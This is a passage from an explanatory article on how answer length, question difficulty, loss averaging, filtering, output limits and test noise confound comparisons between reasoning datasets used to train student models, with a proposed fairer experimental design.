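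Long examples may also help by teaching the student to write more when tested. In the length experiment by Shen and colleagues, the student trained on 12,000-token examples wrote about twice as much as the one trained on 1,500-token examples, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some of its higher accuracy could come from writing more. But *SELECT2REASON* reports that, on a later set of AIME problems, students trained on its selection of long traces wrote shorter outputs than weaker students, and that students trained on a small random sample tended to repeat themselves. Giving all the students the same output limit at test time would help separate what they learned from how much they write.

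## How do length and difficulty distort comparisons between trained models?

Suppose a developer trains one student on dataset A and another on dataset B, and student B scores five points higher. The developer would like to conclude that B has better tasks. But if B has longer answers or harder questions, the two students probably differ in other ways too, and any of these could produce the gap:

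| What may differ | How it can produce a gap |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | With the same number of examples, longer answers give the student more text to learn from. |
| Optimiser steps | Each step updates the student's parameters once. With the same batch size, more examples mean more steps. |
| Teacher | A teacher that writes longer answers may also reason better, or worse. |
| Truncation | Training software often cuts off examples above a set length, so the student never sees how the longest ones end. |
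| Answer length at test time | A student that learned from long answers may write long ones, which can run into a limit or please a judge. |
| Difficulty mix | One dataset may have more questions at the level of the test. |
| Contamination | One dataset may have more semantic duplicates of test items. |

### Equal numbers of examples, unequal amounts of text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, started with about 93,000 mathematics problems, each with a trace by DeepSeek-R1. They compared ten ways of choosing 10,000 of them, and trained the same seven-billion-parameter student on each selection for five passes in batches of 32. Every student therefore had about 1,560 optimiser steps, but the amount of text varied by a factor of four. Six of the ten methods did as follows on eight mathematics tests:

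| How the team chose the 10,000 examples | Tokens per pass | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RSR, a score based on how the student ranks each token of a trace | 34.9 million | 51.2 |
| Random choice | 60.3 million | 55.0 |
| RDS+, similarity to reference problems | 85.2 million | 58.2 |
| DeGMatch | 86.9 million | 60.7 |
| Traces that the student predicts worst | 117.2 million | 57.9 |
| Longest traces | 142.3 million | 58.7 |

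The DeGMatch method first keeps problems that resemble 50 reference problems for the test in question. It then ranks examples by how closely their effect on the model's parameters would match that of the reference problems.

Across all ten methods, token count and score have a rank correlation of 0.85. A method that picks longer traces may also pick better problems, so this doesn't prove that the extra tokens raised the scores, but it makes several of the gaps hard to interpret. DeGMatch beat random choice by 5.7 points with 44% more text. RSR lost to random choice with 42% less text. It was designed to choose between several traces for the same problem, so when used across different problems, it may have done badly mainly because it picked short traces.

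DeGMatch's lead over the longest traces is more convincing, because its student trained on 39% less text. But this comparison has another confound, because DeGMatch selected data and trained a student separately for each kind of test, while a single student trained on the longest traces took all eight tests.

Training on more text doesn't always produce a better model. In programming, the student trained on the longest traces scored lower on both tests than the student trained on a random selection (16.3 against 19.4, and 13.7 against 15.5), even though the longest traces had 70.7 million tokens and the random selection had 39.1 million.

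A score that seems to measure something else can also select for length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* examined methods that keep the traces to which a model assigns the highest average probability. These methods consistently favoured traces with longer reasoning steps, so comparing such a selection with a random one partly compares step lengths.

### How much does each example count?

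Two students can train on the same text and still learn different amounts from its long examples. For each token in a training answer, the software computes a loss, which is higher the less probable the student found that token. It then averages the losses in a batch and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average. There are two common ways to take it:

average over tokens = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ℓ<sub>*it*</sub>) / (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n<sub>i</sub>*)

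average over examples = (1 / *B*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [(1 / *n<sub>i</sub>*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ℓ<sub>*it*</sub>]

Here ℓ<sub>*it*</sub> is the loss on token *t* of example *i*, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in that example, and *B* is the number of examples in the batch. In a batch with one example of 12,000 tokens and three of 1,000 tokens each, the long example carries 12,000 / 15,000 = 80% of the weight in the average over tokens, but 25% in the average over examples. In the average over examples, each of its tokens counts for a twelfth as much as a token in a short example.

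*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in the line of code that computes this average. In one run the answers become concise, and in the other they become rambling. Either average is valid, and a developer may want both. The fine-tuning recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first averages over tokens, then switches to averaging over conversations to reduce the influence of long outputs.

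Developers can also switch between the two by accident. A batch is often too large for a computer's memory, so the software processes it in parts and averages the results. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that this can turn equal weight per token into equal weight per example. If the software processes the batch above one example at a time, the long example's weight falls from 80% to 25%. If it processes the batch as two pairs, the long example has 12/13 of the weight in its pair, or 46% of the total. The weighting therefore depends on how much memory the developer's computers have.

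*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in two widely used training programs and in early versions of a third. After it was corrected, a student's average on six tests rose from 48.3 to 49.1, which is within the variation between training runs. One program also had a second error that affected scores far more. It passed only the first part of each batch to the optimiser, so the student learned nothing from the rest. Correcting that error alone raised the average to 53.4. Several research teams had used students trained with the faulty software as their baseline, which made their own methods look better than they were.

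Ordinary training settings can matter just as much. Limozin and colleagues reproduced another team's baseline, which used a tenth of the learning rate in their own setup, twice the batch size and a different schedule. The baseline averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 for their own settings on the same data. Students A and B could therefore differ by five points even if their datasets were identical.

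### Keeping only correct answers

Developers often discard a teacher model's wrong answers, which changes the difficulty mix. Suppose a dataset starts with 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. After filtering, 450 easy and 150 hard tasks remain, so the share of hard tasks falls from 50% to 25%.

A better teacher changes the mix less. If it solved 60% of the hard tasks, 300 would remain and make up 40% of the mix. Comparing two teachers with this filter therefore also means comparing two difficulty mixes.

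If correct answers average 1,000 tokens on easy tasks and 6,000 on hard ones, as in the earlier invented example, the 450 easy answers have 450,000 tokens and the 150 hard ones have 900,000. The hard tasks then make up a quarter of the examples but two thirds of the text. The way the software averages the loss determines which of these shares describes their influence on the student.

Real filters have similar effects. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset whose developers generated several answers to each question in the MATH training set and kept the correct ones. The share of questions from the hardest level fell by 51.1%. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, the developers sampled four answers to each question. All four were wrong for 31,470 questions, which the developers left out of fine-tuning but later used in reinforcement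 learning. Another 9,647 questions got one correct answer and so supplied one trace each, while an easy question could supply four.

Some of the lost questions were probably broken, so the filter may also improve a dataset. A developer who wants to keep the original mix can make more attempts at the hard tasks. In the example above, each correct answer takes about 1.1 attempts on an easy task and 3.3 on a hard one.

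### Do harder tasks give better training data?

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, built 5,723 command-line tasks, had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each one, and trained student models on both the successful and failed attempts. Their largest student, with 32 billion parameters, passed 31.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal, a student of the same size, passed 27.0% after training on 490,520 examples.

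Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this success to difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 39.8% of their tasks, compared with 58.1%, 59.0% and 79.8% for three other synthetic datasets, the last of which was NVIDIA's. They conclude that their harder tasks produced better supervision. NVIDIA had used the same teacher, which removes one possible confound, but several others remain:

- About 226,000 of NVIDIA's examples were mathematics, programming and software engineering data from outside the terminal tasks. All of the Terminal-World examples were terminal tasks.
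- Cheng and colleagues gave the teacher a step-by-step guideline for each task and removed it before training the student. On a sample of 500 tasks, the guidelines raised the teacher's success rate from 27.6% to 39.6% and shortened its successful attempts from 14.3 steps to 12.7.
- The tasks came from different material. Cheng and colleagues started with guides that people had written for AI agents and combined each with a description of an imaginary user. NVIDIA started with short seed descriptions.
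- The student trained on another of the datasets, TermiGen, took the test with different agent software and room for 32,768 tokens instead of 40,960.

It is also uncertain how hard the tasks are. Cheng and colleagues had four models read 300 attempts that the checkers had failed, and by majority vote the models judged that 67.7% had completed the task. If that rate held for all the failures, the teacher's true success rate would be 39.8% + 0.677 × 60.2%, or about 81%, which is close to the pass rate on NVIDIA's tasks. The models may have been too generous, since they could only read the attempts, and NVIDIA's checkers may make mistakes too. The teacher may also have had the guidelines when it passed 39.8% of the tasks, in which case the tasks are harder than that figure suggests. Even so, the 39.8% may reflect strict checkers as much as difficult tasks.

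A better test would compare easier and harder tasks within the same dataset. The paper's closest comparison is between student models trained on 1,000 attempts at tasks built from one guide and student models trained on 1,000 attempts at tasks that linked several guides from different fields. The models trained on linked tasks scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 10.1% versus 9.0% at eight billion parameters and 15.7% versus 13.5% at 14 billion. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so these gaps are about one task and two tasks.

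The evidence for keeping failed attempts has the same weakness. At each model size, students trained on about 2,300 successful attempts solved only two fewer tasks than students trained on a reduced dataset of the same size. Even the lead over NVIDIA's student is only four tasks, 28 to 24.

### Output limits and judges

Suppose student models A and B, trained on different datasets, would each solve 60% of a test's problems with no limit on output length. If the test has a token limit that cuts off a fifth of B's correct answers and none of A's, B scores 48% and appears to be 12 points worse. The lower score is fair if users will face the same limit, but it is weak evidence of which dataset taught better reasoning.

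Token limits can also exaggerate what a student learned. Before training, the student in the DeGMatch experiments reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on 21.4% of its outputs, often because it went on to invent new problems or repeat itself. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 1.2% to 39.2% after training on 10,000 random traces, and some of that gain must come from learning to finish an answer and stop.

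The fairest token limit may differ between student models. Limozin and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, which suited their students because no training trace was longer than that. A student trained on 12,000-token traces would probably have had many answers cut off at that limit.

When a model judges open-ended answers, its preference for long ones can have the opposite effect. Besides making the students write similar amounts, as in the experiments with Alpaca's longest responses, a developer can correct the results statistically. If *p* is the chance that the judge prefers B's answer, the correction fits a formula such as:

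log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = quality gap + *b* × length gap

The coefficient *b* measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. Setting the length gap to zero then estimates how often B would win if its answers were as long as A's. For example, if B wins 65% of its comparisons, the left side is 0.62. If length accounts for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

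Correcting for answer length can remove too much of a model's advantage or too little. If the model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the correction removes a real advantage. If they also differ from the other model's in layout or tone, the correction may leave part of the bias in place.

Scores for selecting training data can have this second problem. Lee and colleagues used a simple version of their method to rank traces by how well they matched reference problems for a mathematics competition. The ranking correlated with trace length at 0.72. When they replaced the reference problems with unrelated ones whose traces were equally long and predictable, they got nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.86). The score therefore mostly reflected general properties of the traces.

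They then used regression to remove the effects of length, predictability and the size of the parameter changes. The correlation with length fell to between −0.11 and −0.17, but rankings based on the real reference problems still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with rankings based on unrelated ones. Judges' scores could have the same problem, and a developer who checked only the correlation with length would miss it.

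### Noise in small tests

Many of the comparisons in this field use AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If a student's true accuracy is 50% and it attempts each problem once, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such students' scores is about 13 points if their results are independent. It is usually smaller in practice because students tend to miss the same problems, but a lead of three problems, or 10 points, could still easily be luck.

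Making several attempts at each problem removes only part of this noise. Lee and colleagues estimate that AIME scores have a standard error of 0.8 to 1.2 points with 16 attempts per problem. When they split the attempts into two groups of eight, the groups' scores differed by up to 5.8 points.

Their standard error measures only the random variation between attempts on those particular problems. A student that always solves half of all AIME-style problems and never solves the other half would get the same score on a given set of problems no matter how many attempts it made. But its score on a new set of 30 problems would typically be about 9 points from 50%. Only using more problems can reduce the variation that comes from which problems are chosen.

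Training adds a third source of random variation, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect the student model. Lee and colleagues trained on each selection only once, so their standard errors don't include this variation.

### Matching tokens or matching examples

A developer can compare two datasets using the same number of examples or tokens from each. Matching the number of examples shows which ones to choose when each takes a fixed amount of work, for instance because a person has to check it. Any benefit from extra length then counts as part of the example's value. Matching the number of tokens shows which text makes the best use of a fixed amount of training. The two comparisons can favour different datasets without contradicting each other.

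Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) matched token counts in *PRIOR*, a study of models that answer questions about images. Their student model could zoom in on part of an image or run Python code. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. Most of the examples used a tool at least four times, often with little reasoning before each use. The team suspected that this reasoning mattered, so they ranked the tool-using examples by the average length of reasoning before each use and kept those with the longest. They also kept some examples without tools to preserve the balance between the two kinds.

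The selection had 320 of the original 2,000 examples, or 16%, but about 25% of the tokens the student is trained to produce. The team ran four passes over it instead of one and reduced the batch size, so that both students trained on roughly the same number of tokens in 50 optimiser steps. On 6,431 test questions, the student trained on the selection scored 69.75% and the one trained on all 2,000 examples scored 66.24%.

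Matching the tokens created a new difference, because one student saw each example four times and the other saw each example once. The selection might also have had a better mix of examples. Hu and colleagues therefore trained more students, all with the same reinforcement learning afterwards:

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| All 2,000, one pass | 66.24% |
| Random selection with the same number of examples, tokens and passes | 66.67% |
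| Random selection that also has a similar mix of sources, tools, numbers of tool uses and total lengths | 68.39% |
| Most reasoning before each tool use | 69.75% |
| Most reasoning in total | 65.15% |

The first random selection shows that four passes over fewer examples gave almost no benefit by themselves. The second suggests that the mix of examples explains 1.72 points of the remaining 3.08-point gap, leaving 1.36 points for the reasoning before each tool use. Choosing by total reasoning gave the lowest score in the table, probably because an example can have a high total just because it includes many tool uses. If the team had compared only the first and fourth rows, it could have credited the whole 3.5 points to longer reasoning before each tool use.

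Hu and colleagues also shortened the reasoning directly. They took a larger selection of 720 examples and deleted the middle sentences of the reasoning before each tool use, leaving about half of it. They trained for twice as many passes to make up for the lost tokens, and the score fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. Unlike any selection method, this keeps the tasks the same. But the cuts may have made the reasoning incoherent as well as short, and the student model was trained on the rest of each example twice as often.

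When the team repeated the main comparison with three random seeds, the average gap was 2.1 points instead of 3.5. The 1.36-point lead over the better-matched random selection could be due to chance, because it came from one run of each and the scores of the students trained on all 2,000 examples had a standard deviation of 1.08 points.

The result also depends on whether the student can use the tools during the test. With the tools switched off, the student trained on all the examples scored 68.90% and the one trained on the selection scored 68.57%. Training on the selection seems to have improved the student's use of the tools but not its general ability to answer questions.

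Datasets matched on both tokens and examples can still differ in an important way. In an earlier experiment, Hu and colleagues built three datasets of 2,000 examples with similar total lengths but different numbers of tool uses. Because the totals were similar, more tool uses meant less reasoning before each one. That reasoning averaged 623 tokens in the dataset with one use per example and 161 in the dataset with four or more.

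### A fairer design

To separate length from difficulty, a developer can train students on all four combinations of short or long answers and easy or hard questions. Suppose the scores are:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50% | 52% |
| Long answers | 54% | 60% |

Long answers add 4 points with easy questions and 8 with hard ones, for an average of 6. Hard questions add 2 points with short answers and 6 with long ones, for an average of 4. Comparing only the short, easy set with the long, hard set would show a 10-point gap, with no way to tell how much of it came from length and how much from difficulty.

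Long answers to easy questions and short answers to hard ones are the most difficult to find. A developer can get them by having one teacher model answer each question many times and keeping a short and a long correct answer, so that length varies while the questions stay the same. Difficulty labels should come from measured pass rates, once broken tasks have been removed.

The developer should then run the comparison twice, first with equal numbers of examples and steps, then with equal numbers of tokens. In the DeGMatch data, it would take about 23,600 random traces to match the amount of text in the 10,000 longest. At a batch size of 32, the random set would need about 3,690 optimiser steps instead of 1,560. Raising its batch size to 76 would bring the number of steps back to about 1,560, although a larger batch may need a different learning rate.

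Each comparison also needs a random selection from the same pool, preferably one with a similar mix of sources and topics. All the students should be trained with the loss averaged in the same way and checked for contamination by the same method. It helps to report test scores under more than one output limit, along with the average answer length and the share of answers that reached the limit.

Finally, the developer has to repeat the training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.08 points, as in the *PRIOR* experiment, the standard error of the difference between two averages of *n* runs is 1.08 × √(2 / *n*). With three runs per dataset, that is about 0.9 points. For a gap of 1.36 points to be twice the standard error, the developer needs about five runs per dataset.

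The full design needs 50 training runs, because the four combinations and the random selection are each tested with two kinds of matching and five runs per kind. Lee and colleagues needed about 60 to 70 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) to train each student on 10,000 examples, so 50 runs of that size would take more than 3,000. A developer could avoid most of this computation by using smaller selections, though the results might not hold for larger ones.
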